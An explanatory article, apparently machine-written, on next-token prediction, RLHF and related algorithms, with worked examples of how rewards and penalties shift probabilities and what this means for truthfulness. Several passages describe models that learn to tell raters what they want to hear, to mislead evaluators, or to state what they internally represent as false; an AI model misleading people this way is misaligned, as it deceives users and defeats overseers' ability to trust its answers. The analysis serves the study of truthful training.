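# Training chat models by feedback on their predictions, and what it does to their truthfulness

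## How chat models are trained, and what it means for them to be truthful

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a large neural network that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, and later train it on scores that people, other models or automatic checks give to its own answers. High-scoring answers are often true, but not always, and researchers disagree about how far training on scores makes a chat model truthful.

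### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Thinking of tokens as words does little harm. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), uses the example "The cat sat on the". The model gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana", some to "aardvark", and some to every other token.

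To generate an answer, a program picks one token, usually one with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model, which predicts the next token. This repeats until a special token marks the end. A reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred predictions, and each token picked affects the predictions that follow. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives most of the probability to "Canberra" and a small share to "Sydney". If the program happens to pick "Sydney", the model bases every later prediction on a text in which Sydney is the capital.

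A probability of 80 per cent on "Canberra" is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next in a passage like this one, so if the passage's writer is likely to get the fact wrong, the wrong word may be the best prediction. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could imitate a common human misconception by stating as fact that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

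### The stages of training

In pretraining, the developer shows the model the beginnings of passages from an enormous amount of existing text and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that this token gets a higher probability next time. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, from the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the model learns to give "way" a high probability after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

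Base models complete documents, so they may not answer a question put to them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since the prompt looks like the start of a list of questions. In another of his examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has also been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Both models name the right president, and the visible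 difference is in the form of the reply.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the next stage. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. At first, people wrote most of these examples, but Lambert reports that large collections of model-written examples now work best for most tasks. The training is still next-token prediction, with special markers separating the user's turn from the model's. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the correction so that the model learns to predict only the replies.

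In feedback training, the model learns from scores on its own responses instead of from answers supplied by the developer. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a cycle in which the model generates responses to a prompt, each response is scored for quality, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards for them. Here, each next token is an action and the score is the reward. Only responses that the model generates can receive a reward, so the process largely shifts probability among responses that the model was already somewhat likely to produce.

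The number can come from different sources. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), it derives from the judgements of raters, who compare responses and pick the better one, usually through a second model that has learned to predict their picks. Where a task has a known answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, a program can compare the response with that answer. This gives a checkable reward, which doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method for open-ended tasks. Developers write the criteria for a good response, another language model judges the response on each one, and the judgements are combined into one number. This extends scoring well beyond mathematics, but makes it depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

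Actual training is more complicated than this outline. In Lambert's account, some developers now train several specialist models, each with a great deal of reinforcement learning in its own field, and then use them all to teach one final model. The stages after pretraining used only about 5 per cent of the total computing for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that made checkable rewards famous in early 2025, but the scale of those stages has grown dramatically since.

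### Correction and score

"Feedback on a model's predictions" can mean two very different procedures for changing the same network. The first is correction, in which the model predicts a token and the training program compares it with the token that actually came next in a text. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both work this way. In the second, the model produces its own output and receives a score for it. This score is the "feedback" in feedback training.

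Correction carries a lot of information because it supplies the expected token at every position. A score is normally one number for the whole response, so it doesn't show which tokens affected it or include an example of a better response. But a score can push a model away from a response. Lambert counts this negative feedback among the main differences from imitation, which only provides text to copy.

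Correction and scoring also treat errors differently. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that training a model to imitate human text does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. A rater can penalize the made-up fact and ignore the synonym, which is an advantage for truthfulness, provided that the rater notices that the fact is made up. If a training text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, correction raises the probability of "Sydney". Scoring does the same if the rater believes that Sydney is the capital. Neither procedure measures truth directly, because correction measures agreement with a text and a score measures whatever the scorer looks at.

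### Where training on human judgements came from

RLHF began with robots and video games. Lambert traces it back to TAMER, an early method in which people scored a program's actions one by one. The modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who wanted to train programs on tasks whose goals are hard to write down as rules. For example, it is hard to define scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors, and a person can't demonstrate a movement for a machine whose body is nothing like a human's. But people can often recognise the right behaviour, so contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their picks, and the program trained on those predictions because it needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice,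 more than a person could sit through.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. Their raters chose the best of four texts, judging either style (cheerful or vividly descriptive) or quality as a summary. Stiennon and colleagues then concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests like those OpenAI's customers were sending, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their reason was that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions "helpfully and safely". Their InstructGPT models were the direct forerunners of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained using the same methods with slight changes in data collection.

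All of this work depends on people being able to recognise good output. They nearly always can when judging a backflip, but their accuracy on a factual claim varies with what they know and how long they spend checking. In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries, but suspected that some just looked for sentences copied from the original, which was a quick way to ensure accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters more thoroughly and monitoring how often raters and researchers agreed. Closer supervision helps with carelessness, but it helps less when the supervisors can't tell what is true either.

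### Truthful, honest, calibrated, or only convincing

Evans and colleagues distinguish three properties that people tend to conflate when they call a machine "truthful". A system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if what it believes is true. These definitions require only the common-sense notion of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

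*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) frames calibration as whether a system's probabilities match how often things actually occur. When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 90 per cent, about nine in ten of them are right. Apparent truthfulness is how truthful an output looks to the person judging it.

An example shows how truthfulness, honesty, calibration and apparent truthfulness differ. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a chat model replies that it is Sydney, where the federal parliament meets, and that it is 90 per cent sure. The reply is not truthful, since the capital is Canberra. If the model internally represents Sydney as the capital, the reply is an honest mistake. If it represents Canberra as the capital but training has made it more likely to answer "Sydney", the reply is dishonest. A model that represents Sydney as the capital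 but answers "Canberra" is truthful but dishonest. One reply can't show whether the model is calibrated, because the model could be wrong here and still be right in nine out of ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence. The reply may seem truthful to a hurried rater who knows nothing about Australian government, because it includes a detail about parliament and admits some doubt, but a rater who knows the capital will see the error.

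Apparent truthfulness matters because raters can only reward how truthful an answer looks to them after whatever checking they do, and this may not match the facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) therefore counts how often a model's answers are correct separately from how often human evaluators approve of them.

Papers use these words differently, and "honest" causes the most confusion. Ouyang and colleagues take it to mean not fabricating information or misleading the user. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, so an honest mistake is impossible by definition. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) requires that a model recognize what it does and doesn't know and express that knowledge faithfully. A reported gain in "honesty"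 may therefore mean that a model is more accurate, that it admits ignorance more often, or that its output better matches its internal state. The narrow sense from Evans and colleagues is the most useful for studying what training does, because it distinguishes mistakes from lies.

Honesty is also the hardest to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between dishonesty (stating something "believed" to be false) and incompetence (stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true), and says that researchers can sometimes read a model's assessment from its internal workings. Where they can't, honesty has no operational definition. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard partly because it can be checked against facts about the world, without knowing what a machine believes. They also caution that a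 system that makes no statements never states a falsehood, so any count of falsehoods means little without the number of questions answered.

### Representing the world and reporting it

On these definitions, a true answer normally requires the model's internal states to match the world and its output to match those states. Training pushes the model to represent the world accurately if doing so helps it predict better or earn more reward. It pushes the model to report its internal states accurately if doing so improves prediction or earns more reward, even when a different output would be more pleasing.

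Goldstein and Levinstein set out the case for doubting that training pushes language models to represent the world or to report it accurately. Models learn to predict text and then, roughly, to tell people what they want to hear, and "there is no direct pressure to represent the world nor to represent truth". There might still be indirect pressure to represent the world, because much text is about the world and is easier to predict for a system that keeps track of it. Goldstein and Levinstein go on to argue that language models do have such representations. There may also be indirect pressure to report accurately, since a rater who looks things up is more likely to approve accurate answers, although the reward records only the rater's approval.

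The two pressures can also conflict. Evans and colleagues describe training that rewards a false statement but also penalises dishonesty. A model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, so the pressure on what it reports makes its internal representation less accurate. They call this outcome strategic delusion.

One common view is that feedback training mainly affects how a model reports what it has already learned. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, in which the base model already has most of the ability and later stages draw it out. He thinks this view fits light training better than the compute-heavy training of current frontier models, so it doesn't settle the question for those models. It remains open which of three effects feedback has under each kind of reward. It may lead a model to represent the world more accurately. It may leave the representation roughly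 as pretraining made it and change how faithfully the output reflects it, for better or worse. Or it may mainly make answers seem true to whoever or whatever scores them.

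## How positive and negative feedback changes next-word predictions

A language model first gives every token a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. It then converts the logits into probabilities using a function called the softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all tokens:

p(v) = exp(logit of v) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over every token

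The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Correction and feedback training both raise and lower logits, by almost the same rules.

### Two rules for moving a logit

In pretraining, the program tries to raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. That logarithm equals the token's own logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. Raising the token's own logit increases the first part one for one. Raising any logit also increases the total, in proportion to that token's probability, and this counts against the result. Putting the two parts together, each logit moves by

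step size × (1 if this is the actual next token, otherwise 0, minus p(v))

Training raises the score (logit) of the actual next token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If the model was already nearly certain of the right token, the scores barely change.

Feedback training has no actual next token to compare with. The model samples a token, the token earns a reward, and the program tries to raise the reward that the model earns on average. The slope of that average turns out to be the reward times the slope of the sampled token's log-probability, averaged over the tokens the model samples. So the same bracket comes back with a multiplier in front:

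step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 if this is the sampled token, otherwise 0, minus p(v))

REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, subtracts a baseline, often the average reward, from each reward before updating the model. This makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update, because giving every token the same reward would produce changes that cancel out. The baseline also determines which feedback counts as positive. A reward of 6 out of 10 makes a token more likely if the baseline is 4 and less likely if it is 8.

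Both formulas treat the logits as if the program could set them directly. In practice it adjusts the parameters that produce them, so a change made for one context also affects predictions in others.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model considers only three tokens. The step size is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
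|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Correction towards Canberra | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Model samples Sydney, reward −1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Model samples Sydney, reward +1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

Correction raises Canberra's logit by 0.5 and lowers Sydney's by 0.4 and Melbourne's by 0.1. The penalty lowers Sydney's logit by 0.6 and raises Canberra's by 0.5 and Melbourne's by 0.1. The resulting probabilities are nearly the same, even though the penalty used only the fact that Sydney was a bad answer. Canberra gains under the penalty because the model already gave it a high probability.

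The effect of the same penalty depends on the model's starting probabilities. Suppose the model gives Sydney 0.50, Melbourne 0.40 and Canberra 0.10, and it samples Melbourne. A well-informed rater gives −1. Sydney then rises to 0.71, while Canberra slips from 0.100 to 0.096 because its logit rises less than Sydney's. The correct rating has made the model more confident in a different false answer. Negative feedback identifies an error without supplying the right answer, so the probability goes mostly to answers that were already likely. Further rounds can correct this, because the model will now sample Sydney more often and be penalized for it, but only if the raters recognize that error too and Canberra is probable enough to be sampled.

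The last row of the table shows a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital. One approving score raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.40 to 0.65. The model will then say "Sydney" more often, which gives raters with the same belief more chances to approve it.

The two rules are more closely related than the example suggests. If Canberra gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average feedback update is the correction update multiplied by Canberra's current probability. At a probability of 0.5 it is half as large, and at 0.01 a hundredth as large. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same relation in reverse, with correction equivalent to feedback training in which the right token gets a reward of 1 divided by its probability and every other token gets 0. This reward is very large when the right token is very improbable, so training on a text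 can teach the model a fact it would almost never have guessed, whereas ordinary feedback can reinforce the right token only after the model guesses it.

Wu and colleagues then changed these implied rewards during pretraining, giving some models a larger reward for the actual next token and others a smaller one. The larger reward made predictions more concentrated. Models with more concentrated predictions did better after reinforcement learning on mathematics, contrary to the usual intuition that a model should start with a wide spread of options to explore.

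Correction fits the model's probabilities to frequencies in text, whereas feedback by itself moves them towards certainty about whichever answer scores best. If 60 per cent of texts continue with Canberra and 40 per cent with Sydney, correction stops changing the model's probabilities, on average, once they reach 0.6 and 0.4. If instead 60 per cent of raters approve of Canberra and 40 per cent approve of Sydney, Canberra scores higher on average at every stage, so feedback keeps raising its probability until it has all of it.

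### One score for many tokens

A chat model's answer contains many tokens but usually receives only one score. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. The simplest form of feedback training multiplies this sum by the reward, which gives every token the same reward.

A penalty doesn't change all tokens by the same amount. It mostly affects those where the model could easily have said something else. If the model gave "of" a probability of 0.99 in "the capital of Australia", a penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01, while the logit of "Sydney", at 0.40, falls by 0.6. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that this protects grammar and stock phrases that occur in wrong answers.

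Negative feedback can also lower the probability of accurate tokens. Suppose a rater rejects a ten-sentence biography because one date is wrong. The nine accurate sentences lose some probability along with the date. If the rater overlooks the error and approves the biography, the wrong date becomes more likely along with the accurate sentences. The method relies on repetition to correct this. Over many sampled biographies, the accurate sentences appear in both approved and rejected answers, so their gains and losses partly cancel, whereas the wrong date appears mainly in rejected ones. This requires many samples and a rater who notices the wrong date reasonably often.

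*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) provides direct evidence that rejected answers contain good material. It compares fine-tuning Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 worked solutions with correct final answers and on the same number with incorrect ones, all to the same problems. Training on the incorrect solutions still improved the model substantially, although it did 5 to 10 per cent worse than the model trained on correct ones. Many of the failed solutions included sensible steps and attempts to check the work, and a single negative score makes all of these less likely.

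A score for the whole answer can also change how a model works out its answer. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find the product of a string of bits, each +1 or −1. In one set-up, a quarter of the training examples worked through the product step by step and the rest gave only the final answer. After pretraining, the models wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time they guessed, with a 50% chance of being right.

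If training keeps only the correct answers, worked solutions become more common with each round. They make up 25 per cent of all answers but 40 per cent of the correct ones. If the model learns to match that share, they are 57 per cent of the correct answers in the next round and 73 per cent in the one after. In the experiments with 50-bit strings, models that had stayed at chance through millions of pretraining examples reached 100 per cent accuracy soon after the switch to feedback, when they always chose the most probable token. They had learned how to compute the product from text, not from the score, and feedback made them use that method much more often. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the text contains correct demonstrations of the method, if only rarely.

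*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole process into one training program by giving each token a weight. Pretraining text has a weight of 1, and the user's prompt in a fine-tuning example has a weight of 0. When the model generates its own answers, each token of a correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the share of sampled answers that were correct. If two out of eight are correct, each token in those two has a weight of 4. Wrong answers get a weight of 0, so they lose probability only because the correct ones gain it. Dividing by the share of correct answers compensates for the difficulty of the question, since plain REINFORCE gives more influence to questions that the model already tends to get right.

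### Turning raters' choices into a reward

Raters usually pick between two answers, but feedback training needs a number for each one. The standard way of getting from picks to numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score and makes the chance of a pick depend on the gap:

probability that a rater picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

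With equal scores, the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent and a gap of 2 makes it 88 per cent.

A network called the reward model produces these scores. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the part that predicts tokens with a "reward head". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this head as multiplying the network's internal features of a prompt and answer by learned weights and adding up the results. Training raises the score of the answer the rater picked by 1 minus the probability the formula gave that pick, and lowers the other answer's score by the same amount. This is the same correction rule as before, with the rater's pick in place of the actual next token.

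A reward-model score therefore measures how likely raters are to pick an answer. If seven out of ten raters prefer a fluent paragraph naming Sydney to a curt reply naming Canberra, the score gap that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, in favour of the Sydney answer. Developers' instructions to raters can change that proportion, but the formula fits whatever choices the raters make.

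The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and no zero point separates good answers from bad ones. Training programs commonly handle this by subtracting the average score of a batch. Zhu and colleagues note that the same answer can then receive positive or negative feedback depending on the other answers in the batch. If all the sampled answers to a question are false, the most appealing one still scores above the average and becomes more likely. Scoring checkable answers +1 if right and −1 if wrong avoids this, because a wrong answer can never score above the average.

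### The KL penalty

A reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and a chat model trained hard against it may find strange ones that score well for no good reason. Developers often guard against this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

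average reward − β × KL divergence from the old model

where β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact best solution. For any answer y, the objective averages the quantity reward(y) − β × log(new(y) ÷ old(y)). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β × log(new(y) ÷ (old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β))). The products in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all answers, but dividing each by their total, Z, makes them a proper set of probabilities and only adds a constant to the objective. What remains is −β times the divergence between the new model and that rescaled version of the old one. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match, so the best new model is

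new(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) ÷ Z

Suppose the reward in the Canberra example is +1 for Canberra and −1 for the other two cities. With β at 10, the model should end at 0.55 for Canberra, 0.36 for Sydney and 0.09 for Melbourne, which is barely a change. With β at 1, the figures are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. With β at 0.1, Canberra has nearly all the probability. Sydney remains four times as likely as Melbourne in all three cases because the penalty preserves the old odds between answers with equal rewards, whether they are true or false. An answer that had zero probability before training will still have zero afterwards, however high its reward.

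The formula applies to whole answers, and training only approaches it. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) studies a simplified version that makes the same trade-off separately at each token, with the pretrained model as the old model. Many developers of reasoning models use little or no penalty, which leaves less to stop feedback from driving the model towards certainty. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their standard runs and cite recent work that got better results after removing the penalty.

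### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms appear constantly in research on feedback training, and all of them build on the rules above.

PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) limits how far the model moves on one batch of answers. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it, and stops rewarding further change once the two differ by a set limit, commonly 20 per cent either way. If the model sampled "Sydney" at 0.40, a good score stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.48, and a bad score stops pushing it down once it reaches 0.32, until the next batch. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from each point in an answer. This estimate acts as the baseline, so tokens in the same answer can receive different credit.

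GRPO (group relative policy optimization, 2024) doesn't use a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two out of eight answers are right and rewards are 1 or 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

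DPO (direct preference optimization, 2023) trains the chat model on stored pairs of answers, without a reward model or sampling. Under the KL formula, the best model multiplies old probabilities by exp(reward/β), so the reward for an answer equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the chat model and its old copy. Training on this loss raises the picked answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Another model or a person may have written the answers, so DPO can combine feedback with imitation.

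### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of positive and negative feedback separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, sampling eight answers per problem and checking them with a program. One version learned only by making correct answers more likely, and another only by making wrong answers less likely. The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved in one try and at least once in 256 tries.

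| Training | 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

The model trained only on its wrong answers did almost as well on a single try as those trained on both right and wrong answers. Within 256 tries, it solved as large a share of problems as before training, while the share for the model trained only on correct answers fell by nearly six percentage points. On the 2025 AIME, a hard school maths competition, the model trained on wrong answers solved 53.3 per cent of problems within 256 tries, compared with 46.7 per cent before training, but this is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

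The update rule explains both results. A reward for a correct answer takes probability from every alternative, including other correct solutions, so the model settles on the first few routes that worked. A penalty spreads probability over the alternatives in proportion to what they had. It also stops when the mistakes stop, since a model that no longer produces wrong answers has nothing to learn from. (Zhu and colleagues derive this from the slope of the probability instead of its logarithm, which scales each movement by the sampled token's probability but leaves its direction unchanged.)

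The untrained model could already solve 96.9 per cent of the problems given enough tries, so when training suppressed wrong answers, right ones could take their place. Qwen3-4B scores 94.5 per cent on MATH in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. In a second experiment, training on mistakes alone raised its score with that mode switched off to 94.0 per cent, while training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. This is good evidence that penalties can draw out an ability the model already has, but not that they would teach it an obscure date it has never seen.

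The results are also limited because all the models were from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematics, and the checker was reliable, unlike a rater who misses errors. Performance declined when training on mistakes continued for hundreds of steps. Adding positive rewards at a tenth of their normal weight avoided this decline and matched PPO's score of 76.6 per cent on a single try.

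The kind of wrong answer also affects how much a model learns. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a phase of training in which one additional wrong example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one additional right example. Plausible wrong answers taught the model far more than obviously bad ones, and models trained on them were much better at distinguishing them from correct answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains one model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning, which another model then learns from. These results are encouraging for truthfulness, but someone or something has to identify a convincing answer as wrong before it can be used as a negative example.

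### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Raters are expensive and questions with checkable answers are scarce, but ordinary text has a known continuation at every position. Since 2025, several groups have used such text as a source of rewards. Their models reason before predicting and earn a reward if the reasoning leads to a good prediction.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes out its reasoning, and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 mathematical problems with solutions, using GRPO with eight attempts per position and no KL penalty. They used only positions where a smaller model was unsure of the next token, since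 most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning.

On the hardest positions in held-out text, accuracy rose from 20.4 per cent with ordinary prediction to 23.8 per cent after this training, and on the easiest from 41.6 to 45.1. Before the training, asking the same model to reason first had reduced its accuracy to between 1 and 3 per cent, so learning to do the task at all was much of what it learned. It also gained two to three points on two general knowledge and reasoning tests when it answered with reasoning. The gains on mathematical text are modest. The model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, so the method comes after pretraining despite its name, as Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*.

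An exact-match reward scores a near miss the same as a complete failure. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the real next token with the thought, minus the logarithm of the probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without the thought. A thought that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of about 0.69, and one that lowers it to 0.1 gets about −0.69. The updates apply only to the tokens of the thought. On average, the reward equals the improvement in prediction as measured by the pretraining loss, so it is highest when the thought brings the model's probabilities close to the frequencies in the text, whereas an exact-match reward is highest when the model always names the most likely continuation.

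The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. After identical fine-tuning and feedback training, the averages were 42.5 with the method, 39.9 with the extra pretraining and 39.3 with neither. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8 to 61.3 with the method. Later training narrowed that lead to about five points in both mathematics and science, and the model without the method scored higher on one way of scoring the science tests.

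*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RLPT, a method that trains a model to predict whole sentences, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. Another language model scores the prediction 1 if it means the same as the beginning of the real continuation, and 0 if it doesn't. The first version required the prediction to have the same content as exactly one sentence, which worked badly because some sentences contain a single formula and others half a proof. With the looser rule, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning improved from 77.8 to 80.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A small Llama model gained nearly twelve points on GPQA-Diamond but did not improve on MMLU.

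Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these methods need or fit them to other model designs. Tian and colleagues add a reward for keeping the reasoning to a set length and use ordinary correction for tokens that don't need reasoning. They report relative gains of up to 65 per cent in prediction, with about a fifth of the reasoning. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts Reinforcement Pre-Training to models that refine their internal state several times before predicting, without writing out their reasoning.

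*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) is more sceptical of these methods and calls their reward a "pseudo-reward". Raw text has no objective check, and a passage can usually continue in several valid ways, of which its author chose only one. The paper's proposed method returns to reasoning tasks with verifiable answers.

That objection matters even more for factual claims. These rewards are checkable, and a program that compares characters is hard to fool, but they check agreement with a text. If a travel blog states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the exact-match reward gives 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Canberra", and the judge in RLPT rejects a true sentence that the blogger didn't write. RLP would reward a thought such as "travel writers often take Sydney for the capital", which accurately describes a common mistake, because it makes the blogger's false statement more probable.

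## How feedback differs from fine-tuning on examples of helpful and honest answers

A developer who wants an honest chat model has to decide what an honest answer looks like, and then whether to train the model on examples of such answers or by feedback on its own answers. These decisions determine the content and form of the training signal. Developers can use either form to train for helpfulness or honesty.

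| | Example to imitate | Score on the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A person writes a clear explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old | A rater picks the clearer of two explanations by the model |
| Honesty | A person writes "I don't know" as the reply to a question the model can't answer | A rater marks down an answer with an invented date |

Developers usually pursue honesty in both supervised fine-tuning and feedback training, along with other aims, so feedback training does not come before or after a separate "fine-tuning for honesty" step.

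The same human-written answer can be used for either kind of training. Computer scientist Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggests letting the model write its own answer and having a second model check whether it means the same as the person's. The person's answer then serves for grading rather than copying, so the model isn't penalized for different wording. Goldberg expects this check to be reliable because judging whether two texts agree requires no outside knowledge.

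In 2023 Goldberg and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the choice between feedback and example answers is very important for honesty, even if both can carry the same content. Their reason was that imitating examples teaches a model to make things up.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

In a talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman described what a model learns in pretraining as a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to turn those facts into answers. Suppose one example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". If the model already has this fact, it learns to answer from the facts it has. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives "Solo". If the film was missing from the pretraining text, the model has no facts that lead to that answer, so the example teaches it to guess a plausible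 title, even though the answer is true and its writer was honest.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied article or writing a story. If the model has stored the answer, imitating the example strengthens the link between its knowledge and what it writes. If it hasn't, it may just memorise that question and answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise from the example, as developers intend it to do from all their examples, and learn to answer questions even when it hasn't stored the answers. Developers can't leave such examples out because they have no list of what the model has stored.

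Training a model to copy a stronger model's answers causes the same problem. The two models have learned different facts, so the weaker one learns to make claims without the information to support them. It may also learn to answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

A score avoids the mismatch because it applies to an answer the model itself produced. Invented answers are usually wrong, so over many questions guessing earns worse scores than relying on learned facts. The scorer needs to know whether the answer is right, but not which facts the model has learned. Goldberg adds an argument from learning theory that a teacher who only gives examples may leave out the one that would have corrected a learner's mistaken rule, whereas a learner who tries out answers can discover the mistake.

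A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so Goldberg and Schulman both want some imitation training before reinforcement learning. In Schulman's version, examples teach the model how to express doubt, admit an error or question a false premise, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. The reward for "I don't know" also has to be higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Otherwise guessing scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, and Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why training after pretraining encourages hallucination.

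Goldberg claims that his argument "provably holds" and that developers must therefore use reinforcement learning. He doesn't give a proof, and he assumes the scorer can tell an invented answer from a true one. Schulman was more cautious. He said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters often lacked the information to check a claim. A ranking also shows only which of two answers is better, so it gives little guidance on how much worse a fabrication is than a slight overstatement.

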